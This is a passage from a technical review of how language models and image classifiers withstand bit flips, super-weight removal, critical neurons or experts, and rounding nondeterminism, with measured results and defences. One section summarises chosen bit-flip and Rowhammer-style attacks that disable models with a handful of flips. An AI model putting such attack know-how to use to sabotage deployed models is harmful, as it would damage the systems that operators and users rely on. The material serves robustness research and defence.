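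Tolerance also varied between layers, and in one network the most tolerant layer withstood a bit error rate 2,781 times as high as the least tolerant. Accuracy declined more gradually in fully connected layers and in recurrent layers, which process a sequence step by step, than in convolutional layers. A convolutional layer reuses its weights across the whole image, so one flipped weight causes errors throughout the layer's output. Reagen and colleagues give this as the reason activations in the two largest networks were up to 50 times as tolerant as weights, and it may also explain the difference between layer types.

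The storage format affected how well networks tolerated flipped bits, even though it did not affect accuracy without flips. One network became ten times as tolerant when its weights were stored in 8 bits instead of 16. The 16-bit format had an extra high-order bit that the network did not need, and flipping that bit could cause a larger error than any flip in the 8-bit format.

In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to withstand flipped bits so that memory chips could run at a lower voltage, which saves energy but causes more errors. Tolerating a bit error rate of 1% would cut the memory's energy use by roughly 30%. Ordinary error-correcting codes are little help at that rate, since 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more flips. They instead combined a more robust fixed-point format with two changes to training.

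One way to make a network more robust to flipped bits is to limit all its weights to a narrow range during training. This makes the errors smaller, but it also makes the weights smaller, so it is not obvious why it helps. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* attributes the benefit to the loss function, which is still lower when the gaps between logits are large. A network that cannot use a few large weights has to produce those gaps with many small ones, so training spreads the computation over many weights, as connectionists expected to happen even without such a limit.

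The other change was to flip random bits in the weights during training. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020), an earlier version of the work, specifies that the flips affect the network's output but not the weight update, which the program computes in floating point. Networks trained on one chip's error pattern did badly on other patterns and at other voltages, whereas training on fresh random patterns worked across chips. On CIFAR-10, the full method allowed energy savings of about 20% with 8-bit weights and 30% with 4-bit weights, while reducing accuracy by less than 0.8 and 2 percentage points, respectively. When an attacker chose 320 bits to flip, the error rate was 34% with the full method, compared with 91% for the robust format alone.

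### Single flips in language models

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per run in three language models, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B, all running in FP16. They used 13 tests and made ten random flips per question for each kind of fault. They used greedy decoding so that only the flip could change the answer. The table gives the three models' average accuracy, in per cent, on four of the tests. The weight flips happened while the model was reading the question, and the activation flips while it was producing the first token of its answer.

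| Test | No flip | Flip in a weight | Flip in an activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 76.3 | 74.9 | 73.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.2 | 59.3 | 60.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.4 | 38.2 | 38.5 |

Random flips lower accuracy by a few points on average, but the loss depends heavily on which bit flips. Huang and colleagues flipped a chosen bit in Phi's activations while the model processed BoolQ questions. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 62.8% when they flipped the top exponent bit and stayed above 80% when they flipped any other. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, so that bit alone should lower average accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, which matches the measured average loss from random flips in the same setting.

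The ranking of formats also fits the arithmetic, with integers recovering best from flips, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. Huang and colleagues then changed the format of one matrix multiplication in each of Phi's layers from FP16 to INT8. Without flips, this lowered accuracy by about one point, but it cut the loss caused by a flip from 3.4 to 1.4 points on ARC and from 4.7 to 1.2 on BoolQ. The experiment is good evidence that the bits that change a number most when flipped cause much of the damage, because it changed the format but kept the same model and tests.

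Where and when a flip happens also matters, though usually less than which bit it hits. On ARC, flips in any of Phi's first 29 layers left accuracy between 81.3% and 82.2%, while flips in its last three layers lowered it to just over 80%. This is the opposite of the earlier finding for an image classifier, where damage to early layers did the most harm. Huang and colleagues think later layers of a language model partly correct earlier errors, so errors near the end have too few layers after them to be corrected as much.

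Within the last layer, the most vulnerable step was the matrix multiplication that reduces a long list of numbers to a shorter one, and the most tolerant was the one that expands a short list into a longer one. Huang and colleagues suggest that errors average out during expansion but become concentrated during reduction. Another possible reason is that the reducing step's output goes almost directly into the logits, while the expanding step's output must first pass through the reducing step.

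For multiple-choice questions, the first token decides the answer, so later flips hardly matter. In longer answers, early flips did more lasting harm than late ones, and a few tokens mattered more than the rest. For one mathematics problem, the researchers made 100 flips at every fourth token. Accuracy stayed close to 100% at most positions but dropped by up to 10% at two of them. The researchers suspect that the rest of the answer depends on such tokens, as it does on the numbers in a calculation.

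A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, withstood bit flips in its weights better than an ordinary model. Only 20 to 30% of its experts were active on the two tests, so many flips hit weights that the model was not using. The part that selects the experts was highly sensitive to flips, but it holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

### Flips while the processor is running

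Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers of a graphics processor as it ran six small models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 0.1 to 3.2 billion weights each. In the main experiment, they ran each model 4,000 times with one to eight flips per run, and counted a run as abnormal if it crashed or any token changed.

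On average, 21.7% of runs were abnormal after one flip and 85.6% after eight. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing trouble, the figure for eight flips would be

1 − (1 − 0.217)^8 = 85.9%.

The match is only approximate evidence, since both measured figures are averages over six models. But it suggests that harmless flips do not combine to cause a failure, and that more flips just give more chances to hit a critical bit.

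The team also ran 500 trials for each of ten bit positions in the 32-bit registers. At most about 1% of runs produced a wrong output without crashing for the eight positions below the top exponent bit. For the top exponent bit, the rate reached 23.4% in GPT-2 and 24.2% in Llama 3.2. Flipping the sign bit did far less harm. The team traced one wrong output to a flip that multiplied 0.2 by 2^128, turning it into 6.8 × 10^37.

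Crashes depended much less on which bit flipped. They occurred in roughly 10 to 33% of runs at almost every bit position, mostly because the flip had produced an invalid memory address or register. The bits of an address also differ in value, but even a small error in an address can make the program read the wrong data or stop.

Errors in the last step, which computes the logits, were the most likely to change the output. In the smaller Qwen3 model, more than 18% of them did, compared with about 3 to 6% for the other matrix multiplications and attention, and generally below 2% for the steps that normalise activations. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding about late errors, but the two studies disagree about early layers. In the larger Llama 3.2 model, nearly 30% of errors in the first layer changed the output, far more than in later layers. The studies may disagree because Chai and colleagues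 counted any changed token, while Huang and colleagues counted only changes that made the answer wrong.

Several flips did the most damage to predicting ordinary text and writing summaries, and relatively little to school mathematics. Some models still solved a mathematics problem in about 60% of runs after eight flips. This ranking of tasks is only weakly supported, because running a full test set would have taken too long and the team instead used single examples that a model normally got right or a single passage of text. Larger models in each family had fewer abnormal runs overall, but they did worse on some individual tasks.

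### The spread between damaged copies

*Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reported results for individual damaged copies of a network instead of only an average. Liu and Chen stored the main weight matrices of OPT-125M, a small language model, in INT8 and flipped each bit with a probability of 3 × 10^−4, or roughly 200,000 flips per copy. In 500 trials, most copies kept a nearly normal perplexity, but 26 (5.2%) exceeded 100, and the worst reached 6,442.

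They then ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models at the same bit error rate.

| Model | Flips per copy | Copies with perplexity above 100 | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | about 200,000 | 5.2% | 6,442 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 0.2% | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | about 32,500 |

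A model can survive 15 million flips in INT8, where they add little error overall. By Bacellar and colleagues' formula, the average squared error per weight is about 6.6 squared steps. Rounding the same weights to 4 bits would cause an average squared error of about 24 squared steps, and most models of this size work well with 4-bit weights. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, though, while these flips hit only about one weight in 400 and can change it a lot.

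To find out why some copies of OPT-125M failed, Liu and Chen narrowed down the flips in a few of them until they found single flips that could ruin the model on their own. These flips were all in weights that multiply the same activation, number 706 in its layer. This activation reached a size of about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. Changing a weight by ΔW changes the layer's output by x·ΔW, where x is the activation, so the same flip could change the output 30 times as much there as elsewhere. INT8 limits how much a flip can change a weight, but not the size of the activation that multiplies it.

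The failure rate gives a rough estimate of how many such bits exist. If a copy fails whenever at least one critical bit flips, OPT-125M's failure rate of 5.2% implies about 180 critical bits among its roughly 680 million. The same calculation gives about 115 for Qwen2.5-7B, out of 52 billion, and about three for Llama-2-7B. These estimates assume that every failure came from a single flip, which Liu and Chen confirmed only for the cases they traced.

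An average would hide this pattern. If 95 of 100 copies have a perplexity of 30 and the other five have 2,000, the average is about 129, which is far from the perplexity of any copy. The median would stay at 30 until half the copies had failed. Reagen and colleagues noticed a milder case in 2018. Across 100 damaged copies of the small digit classifier, the average error was 12.2% and the median only 6.8%, because a few copies did much worse than the rest.

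Liu and Chen also tested a remedy. If Q is a rotation matrix, so that QQᵀ leaves any list of numbers unchanged, then a layer's output XW equals

(XQ)(QᵀW).

The computer can therefore store the rotated weights QᵀW and rotate the activations during use. The layer still computes the same function, apart from rounding, but the rotation spreads one large activation over many positions. If it spreads an activation of size 6 evenly over 768 positions, each receives about 0.2. With the rotation, none of the 1,000 copies of any of the four larger models exceeded a perplexity of 100, and the worst copy of Qwen2.5-7B reached 8.4 instead of about 32,500. An existing rotation method, designed for quantisation, did equally well.

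The rotated models still had 8-bit weights, in which flipping a top bit caused the same large change, and flips were just as frequent. The failures in the unrotated models must therefore have come from a flipped top bit combined with an unusually large activation. This supports the connectionists' claim that spreading information protects a network, but it also shows that ordinary training does not spread it evenly enough. The trials left out the scale factors, normalisation weights and word embeddings, so they do not show whether rotation protects against flips there.

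### Flips in the program and the scale factors

Experiments that flip only weights don't test the code and settings a network needs to run. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei (2024) tested a complete model file for an AMD-Xilinx accelerator, a chip for running neural networks. The 5.8-kilobyte file held a small digit classifier with 8-bit weights. They flipped each of the file's roughly 47,000 bits in turn, ran the result on the real chip, and used a second computer to restart the chip whenever it froze.

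About 64% of the flips had no effect and 15% lowered accuracy slightly. The other 21% made the program fail, froze the system or cost more than a fifth of the accuracy. The share of flips with such severe effects depended on the part of the file:

| Part of the file | Size in bytes | Flips with severe effects |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 568 | 0.33% |
| Code for the first convolutional layer | 912 | 22% |
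| Code for the second convolutional layer | 448 | 35% |
| Code for the fully connected layer | 312 | 34% |

A bit of code was therefore 67 to 105 times as likely to be critical as a bit of a weight or bias. The same network in TorchScript, a format for running models on ordinary processors, gave a similar result. Nearly 89% of flips in the header caused severe failures, compared with 1.4% in the part that holds the weights and scale factors.

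Gongye and Fei conclude that quantised networks are "very vulnerable" to faults, but the overall figure of 21% doesn't apply to large models, because weights and biases made up only a tenth of this file and take up nearly all of a language model's memory. Comparing parts of the file is more useful, because it confirms that a program is much more fragile per bit than the weights it uses. A damaged weight may go undetected, though, while a crash is easy to notice.

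Scale factors are a greater concern for the model itself, because integer weights limit the damage from a flipped bit only if the scale factor is correct. On the accelerator, the program divides each layer's results by a scale factor to fit them back into eight bits. In one example, flipping the scale factor's top bit changed it from 134 to 6. The results became about 22 times too large, most of them hit the upper or lower limit of the format, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Flipping the top bit had the same effect in more than half of the layers in ResNet-18 and 35% of those in ResNet-50.

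### Networks without heavy bits

Bacellar and colleagues studied networks built from lookup tables instead of numerical weights. Each table reads a few bits from the previous layer and returns the bit stored for that combination. A table with six inputs stores 64 bits, one for each combination. In the last layer, the network counts how many tables vote for each class.

A flipped bit in such a table changes the output for only one of the 64 combinations, and only from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The error may make later tables read the wrong entries, but it can't grow into a huge number. A flip in the last layer changes the count for a class by at most one vote. No stored bit has a higher place value than another, which is also true of the network with weights of −1 and +1 that served as a counterexample to Dijkstra's proof.

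On a set of benchmarks for small devices, the lookup-table networks stayed accurate at bit error rates where the accuracy of floating-point networks collapsed. The paper's calculations also predict that networks tolerate flips better if they have few connections per unit, few layers and activations with a fixed upper limit. Lookup-table networks combine these features with the lowest possible precision, so the experiments don't show that they are robust only because they lack bits that change a value greatly when flipped.

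Bacellar and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown that such tables can replace a whole transformer or a large convolutional network. They also assume in their formulas that bits flip independently, but a broken line in a memory chip can damage many neighbouring bits at once.

### Which view random flips support

Most bit flips have almost no effect, even when there are millions of them in an INT8 model, which supports the connectionists. When a network does fail, the cause is often a single bit, as Dijkstra's argument suggests, and other copies of the network with just as many flips keep working.

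The storage format accounts for much of the difference between tolerant and fragile networks. One random flip in a weight lowered Phi's average accuracy over the 13 tests from 65.5% to 64.0%, a loss of about 2.4% of its correct answers. If further flips did the same independently, about 30 would halve the number of correct answers from a model in FP16. The two INT8 models with seven billion weights usually withstood more than 15 million flips. The models and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is so large that the most likely explanation is the large effect of flipping exponent bits.

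Whether a neural network degrades gracefully therefore depends on its number format and activations. A network stored in BF16 or FP16 can fail abruptly after very few flips because a flip can make any weight enormous. With integer weights and no extreme activations, the same network would probably decline gradually over a wide range of bit error rates, as image classifiers did under random noise. These experiments don't establish that gradual decline, because Liu and Chen tested the language models at only one bit error rate.

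To test directly whether high-order exponent bits are the main cause of abrupt failure, one could store many copies of the same language model in BF16, ordinary INT8 and rotated INT8, and record each copy's perplexity as random flips accumulate. If these bits are the main cause, single flips should ruin the BF16 copies at different times, while the rotated copies should all get worse slowly and at about the same rate. If single flips also ruined the rotated copies, some other part of the network would have to be responsible.

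## Single weights and bits that a whole model depends on

Language models tolerate slight noise on all of their billions of weights, yet changing a single weight can stop some of them from producing sensible text. The change can make an ordinary weight so large that its effect overwhelms the rest of the network, or it can remove a weight that the network needs to function. A network can have one of these weaknesses without the other.

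### One flip that makes a weight enormous

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) measured how a single bit flip affects the accuracy of 19 image classifiers. The classifiers had six basic designs and covered three tasks: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For the eight classifiers of handwritten digits, the team flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, and measured accuracy after each flip. Doing the same for VGG16 on ImageNet would have taken about 942 days, so for the larger networks they used fewer test images and flipped only exponent bits. For ImageNet, they flipped only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen weights.

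The paper counts a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits lowers the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. The paper's introduction says that all 19 networks had a weight where one flip removed over 90% of the accuracy, but its abstract says only that most did.

The damage came mainly from flips in the top exponent bit, as expected from FP32 arithmetic. Only about half the weights were vulnerable because most of these networks use ReLU. A flip that makes a positive weight enormous produces a huge activation that overrides all the others, but a flip that makes a negative weight enormous usually produces a huge negative number, which ReLU turns into zero. When the team replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative values through, 99% of the weights became vulnerable.

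Doubling the width of the layers left the vulnerable share at 50%, so spreading the computation over more weights gave no protection. This supports the earlier reply on Dijkstra's behalf. By these figures, VGG16 has about 58 million bits that can each remove a tenth of its accuracy if flipped, and a random flip hits one of them about 1.3% of the time.

In five networks, Hong and colleagues also found about 1.6 million damaging bit flips from 0 to 1 and none from 1 to 0. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks a weight, often almost to zero, so these classifiers could apparently lose nearly any single weight without much harm, whereas many language models have single weights whose loss does serious damage.

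### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that some language models depend on a few individual weights, which they called super weights. Most of the models they examined had three or fewer, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six. The table shows the results for Llama-7B, which has one. Accuracy is averaged over seven tests, on which guessing would score about 29%.

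| Version of Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 69.2% | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 764 | 1,211 |
| Super weight set to zero, its main effect restored | 50.1% | 476 | 721 |

Yu and colleagues describe the rise in perplexity as three orders of magnitude, but in these measurements it was 108-fold on web text and 214-fold on Wikipedia. Accuracy stayed slightly above guessing, but the model was useless for writing. The comparison with 7,000 other large weights shows that size alone does not make a weight indispensable.

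The super weight acts through a chain of steps:

1. In one of the model's layers, usually an early one, a single activation becomes unusually large just before the matrix multiplication that reduces a long list of numbers to a shorter one.
2. The super weight multiplies this activation. The product is so large that it makes up nearly the whole of one output, even though that output is a sum of thousands of terms.
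3. Each layer adds its output to the numbers it received, through what engineers call a skip connection. The large value, or super activation, therefore persists through all the later layers, with the same size and position whatever the prompt.
4. At the end of the model, it lowers the scores of very common words and punctuation marks.

Setting the super weight to zero shrank the super activation by 75%. On average, Llama-7B then became about twice as likely to predict "the", five times as likely to predict a full stop and ten times as likely to predict a comma. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with 81% probability. Without the super weight, its most likely word was "the", at 9%. Zhou and colleagues saw the same kind of output from a different Llama model at 2 bits, though the two failures may have different causes.

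The last row of the table shows the result when Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the super activation by hand. This recovered only about 43% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must affect the model in other ways too, perhaps through its smaller effects on other tokens.

Training a model to follow instructions did not move its super weights. They seem to form during the original training and stay in the same positions in models derived from the original model.

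### Neurons that can replace one another

Removing one weight was enough to disable Llama-7B, but other models fail only after losing several parts. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose loss would disable a model. A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes, and masking it means setting it to zero for every input. The team added strong noise to a short text and ranked the neurons by how much they reacted. They then masked the neurons one at a time, starting with the most reactive, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

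Of 21 models tested, with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, 15 collapsed after losing 3 to 10 neurons and the other six after losing 11 to 45. Qwen2.5-72B collapsed after losing only three, which raised its perplexity from 10 to about 22,000. (The paper's abstract appears to attribute an increase of 20 orders of magnitude to this model, but that figure is for Gemma-7B.) After such losses, three models with 70 billion weights or more scored zero on all seven tests. Some of these tests were multiple-choice, where guessing would earn some points, so the models had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

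The collapse is sudden even when measured by perplexity, which is continuous. Llama-3.2-1B has a normal perplexity of 17.9 and a critical set of four neurons. Masking any three of them raised perplexity to between 22.7 and 24.9, but masking all four raised it to 1.6 million. A model that guessed evenly among all its tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000, so the damaged model was assigning high probability to wrong tokens.

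The critical neurons look more like backups for one another than like the tightly coupled circuit Qin and colleagues suggest, in which each neuron depends on the others. If each neuron needed the others, losing one should do serious harm, but Qin and colleagues found that any one of the four was enough to keep this model's perplexity near normal. Such backups make failure rarer but more sudden, as in an error-correcting code.

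Most of the critical neurons were outputs of the same kind of matrix that contains the super weights. Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons are not just those with extreme values, because the collapse was the same in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. That result rules out rounding as the cause, but extreme values could still be responsible, since they would be just as large in 64-bit arithmetic. Masking up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons raised perplexity only gradually.

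### Critical experts

A mixture-of-experts model divides each layer into many small networks, called experts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a few of these experts are indispensable. The table compares removing them with removing the same number of experts at random. The first two rows give average scores on difficult reasoning, mathematics and programming tests, and the last two give average scores on easier tests.

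| Model | Experts removed | Original score | Critical experts removed | Random experts removed | Perplexity, before and after losing the critical experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 | 3.3 and 5.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 | 8.7 and 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 | 6.3 and 10.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 | 3.8 and 6.2 |

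These experts create the same kind of huge, persistent activation as a super weight, but Su and colleagues trace its importance to the attention layers. In most language models, later tokens direct much of their attention to the first token, even when it carries little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The critical experts respond strongly to the first token and give it the huge activation that makes it a sink. Removing them from Qwen3 reduced the attention that the first token received by about 90% in most layers. The attention went to other tokens instead, which disturbed every later step of the computation.

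A damaged model can fail completely on long tasks even when its perplexity rises only modestly. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose by 56%, but the model solved none of the problems from a well-known mathematics competition. A likely reason is that a perplexity test supplies the correct text before each prediction, while a model writing a long solution builds on its own output. On one mathematics test, the damaged models repeated themselves in nearly every answer until they reached the length limit.

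### Whether newer models depend less on single weights

Wesel argued in a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill* (September 2025), that the move to mixture-of-experts models had made super weights less common. Wesel looked for weights with very large input and output activations and set them to zero. All the mixture-of-experts models tested had such candidates, but only Qwen3 lost the ability to write coherent text, while three others kept it.

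Wesel's explanation is that training penalises these models for relying too heavily on any one expert. Qwen3's developers applied the penalty to the average over a large batch of text rather than to each small part of it, which lets experts specialise more. The explanation is plausible but untested, because testing it properly would require training large models both ways.

The research papers support a narrower claim than the post's title. Some mixture-of-experts models seem to have no single fatal weight, but they still depend on a very small part of the network. In Qwen3, the super weights lie in exactly the three experts that Su and colleagues had identified, so the two methods agree where both found something. But Su and colleagues also found critical experts in Mixtral and two DeepSeek models. An expert contains millions of weights, so a model can survive the loss of any one weight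 and still depend on a single expert. Conventional models haven't clearly improved, since the 21 models that Qin and colleagues disabled included several from 2024 and 2025.

### Why noise on every weight misses them

These results are compatible with the wide basins that Chen and colleagues found, where language models kept working with noise on all their weights, because the noise changes a super weight only slightly. If a super weight is 1, random noise with a scale of 0.003 typically changes it by 0.3%. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that moderate increases slightly improved accuracy, so a change of 0.3% should hardly matter.

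Setting the super weight to zero changes that weight by 100%, but the change has a Euclidean length of only 1, compared with about 251 for the noise. It is still about 50 times larger than the noise's change to any single weight, since the noise moves even the most affected of the seven billion weights by only about 0.02. Random noise almost never moves the weights that far in this particular direction.

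Pruning experiments can miss super weights for other reasons. Methods that delete the smallest weights keep super weights, because they are large. Deleting a random 1% of a model's weights removes a given super weight only one time in 100.

Rounding usually preserves a large weight too, as long as the method doesn't cut off extreme values. The quantisation method AWQ multiplied the super weight of Llama-7B by 12 before rounding, which made its relative error smaller. AWQ was not designed to protect super weights, but its search for good scale factors had this effect. Yu and colleagues got a similar benefit by storing the super activation separately when they rounded everything else to 8 bits. This reduced Llama-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia from 5.83 to 5.74, compared with 5.68 without rounding.

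Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 did no serious damage in the image classifiers, but most such flips in a super weight would be as harmful as removing the weight.

### Flips that an attacker chooses

Random flips rarely hit the few bits that matter most, but an attacker who knows a model's weights can search for those bits, much as image attacks use the gradient to find the most damaging direction of change. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reviews several such attacks. In one, 13 flips reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%. In another, three flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version of LLaMA3-8B from 67.3% to zero.

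The second result shows that integer weights protect a model less well against an attacker than against random bit flips. Liu and Chen found the same in eight language models with INT8 weights. Flipping between 2 and 18 bits, chosen by a search for damaging ones, raised each model's perplexity above 100, although most copies of similar models had survived millions of random flips.

Attackers can also cause flips without touching the hardware. In many memory chips, heavy use of some cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring ones and flip their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. Hong and colleagues simulated it with recorded data from 12 sets of memory chips. Even when the attacker could not control where the flips landed in a program running VGG16, the model lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in an average of 15.6 out of 25 runs per set. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed, because most of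 the program's memory held weights. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to produce such flips in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor, and the flips reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%.

### Defences and what they cost

A range check limits how large an activation can become, so that one enormous weight cannot overwhelm the rest. Hong and colleagues tested a fixed limit of 6 and a separate limit for each layer, set to the highest activation observed there in normal use. They also tested 8-bit weights. The last column gives the share of weights in which flipping one bit could still reduce accuracy by a tenth.

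| Network | Protection | Accuracy without flips | Vulnerable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | None | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | Fixed limit of 6 | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | Limit for each layer | 56.5% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | None | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | Fixed limit of 6 | 38.6% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | Limit for each layer | 64.3% | 12.1% |
| Digit classifier (LeNet-5) | None | 99.2% | 49.0% |
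| Digit classifier (LeNet-5) | 8-bit weights | 99.0% | 0% |

Limits based on normal use are clearly better, because they removed most of the vulnerability without reducing accuracy. They would be harder to set in language models, which depend on their huge activations. One expert in Mixtral produces a value of 5,600, while the next highest value from any expert is about 300. A limit that cut off the 5,600 would probably disable the model, but a limit above it would let many damaging values through elsewhere. Each position in a layer might therefore need its own limit. No range check would detect the loss of a super weight, because the loss doesn't make any value too large.

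Error-correcting memory repairs single bit flips wherever they occur, but needs extra check bits to do so. According to *GPUThor* (2026), error correction had been enough to stop earlier attacks on graphics processors, which caused relatively few flips. The paper presents a stronger attack aimed at processors with error correction.

Software can also look for damaged weights, but disabling them can do more harm than the errors themselves. A defence called RADAR checks weights in groups and disables any group that appears damaged. Liu and Chen tested it in trials that flipped 3 bits in 10,000 at random. The models protected by RADAR exceeded a perplexity of 100 every time, while the unprotected ones rarely did. With 512 eight-bit weights in each group, about 71% of the groups contain at least one flip at that rate, so RADAR disabled much of the model to remove errors that were mostly harmless.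 RADAR did better against small numbers of chosen flips.

Restoring the correct values is safer than disabling weights. Karamat and colleagues describe LM-Fix, a method that restores values from stored redundant data and uses up to 5% more memory. It can miss bit flips that have little effect on its fixed test input. Keeping spare copies of only the super weights would take almost no memory, since each model has at most a few. The copies would protect a model against losing a super weight, but not against a flip that makes another weight enormous.

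Rotation, which prevented the worst failures from random flips, also helps against flips chosen to do damage. Liu and Chen ran a new search for damaging bits on each rotated model. Two small models crossed a perplexity of 100 after 79 and 99 flips, and the other six had not crossed it when the test ended at 100 flips. The rotation data added less than 0.6% to the memory needed for the weights. Processing a prompt took 5 to 14% longer, and generating a token took 0.5 to 10% longer.

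Rotation works because it spreads each original weight over a whole column of stored numbers. The model still depends on the same super activation, but no single stored number controls it any more. To change only one original weight, an attacker has to alter the entire column in a coordinated way. Liu and Chen found that a failure caused by one flip in the original model took thousands of flips to reproduce in the rotated one.

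The search for damaging bits may have missed attacks that need fewer bits, just as weak attacks on images have often made defences look better than they were. The counts of 79 and more are therefore upper limits on what an attacker would need. The tests again covered only the main weight matrices, not the scale factors.

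## How rounding differences change generated text

Rounding differences can make a language model generate different texts in two runs with the same prompt and weights, even under greedy decoding. Rounding is the smallest perturbation that affects a network in normal use, and it occurs without a faulty chip or an attacker.

### Why the order of addition varies

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for Thinking Machines Lab, uses 0.1, 10^20 and −10^20 to illustrate how rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Adding the two large numbers first gives 0, and then adding 0.1 gives the correct sum, 0.1. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 first loses the 0.1 to rounding, so then adding −10^20 gives 0.

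*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the result. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the step from 1 to 1.0078, so adding 1 then gives 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 again. In FP32, both orders give the same answer.

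A language model computes sums with thousands of terms, and the order of addition depends on how the program divides the work among the cores of a graphics processor. A server usually processes requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the program may split each sum, for example by turning a sum of 100 terms into five sums of 20 and adding the five results. Splitting a sum can change its rounding, so the last digits of one user's logits can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

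The type and number of processors can also affect rounding. Different chips can run different versions of the same operation, and chips working together must combine their partial sums.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the timing of parallel threads, because the program adds partial results in whatever order the cores finish. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. It repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor and got identical bits each time, and it points out that generating text normally involves no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. Changing the batch size did change the result. This is good evidence that batch size is the main cause on an ordinary server, though both groups agree that the differences come from the order of addition.

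### From a rounding difference to a different text

A rounding difference shifts the logits slightly, and the greedy token changes only if the margin between the top two logits is small enough. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it was 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, a one-step change in one of them was enough to create the tie. This coarse spacing also helps explain why so many of the token changes that Du and colleagues found in BF16 involved exact ties.

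Once one token differs, the model computes every later token from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". The 992 diverged from one another later.

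The amount of rounding error inside the network is a poor predictor of where outputs separate. Du and colleagues measured the difference between a BF16 run and an FP16 run in the last layer before the logits. It averaged 1.02 where the outputs separated and 1.14 at comparable points where they agreed. The two groups differed in their margins. Long answers are therefore more likely to change mainly because they contain more tokens, each of which might have a small margin.

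### The effect of hardware and batch size

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four models with seven or eight billion weights, using greedy decoding. They ran each model in 12 settings, covering every combination of two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before the answer. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 settings for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems.

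| Model and test | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 (tokens) | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, AIME'24 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Reasoning model, MATH500 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
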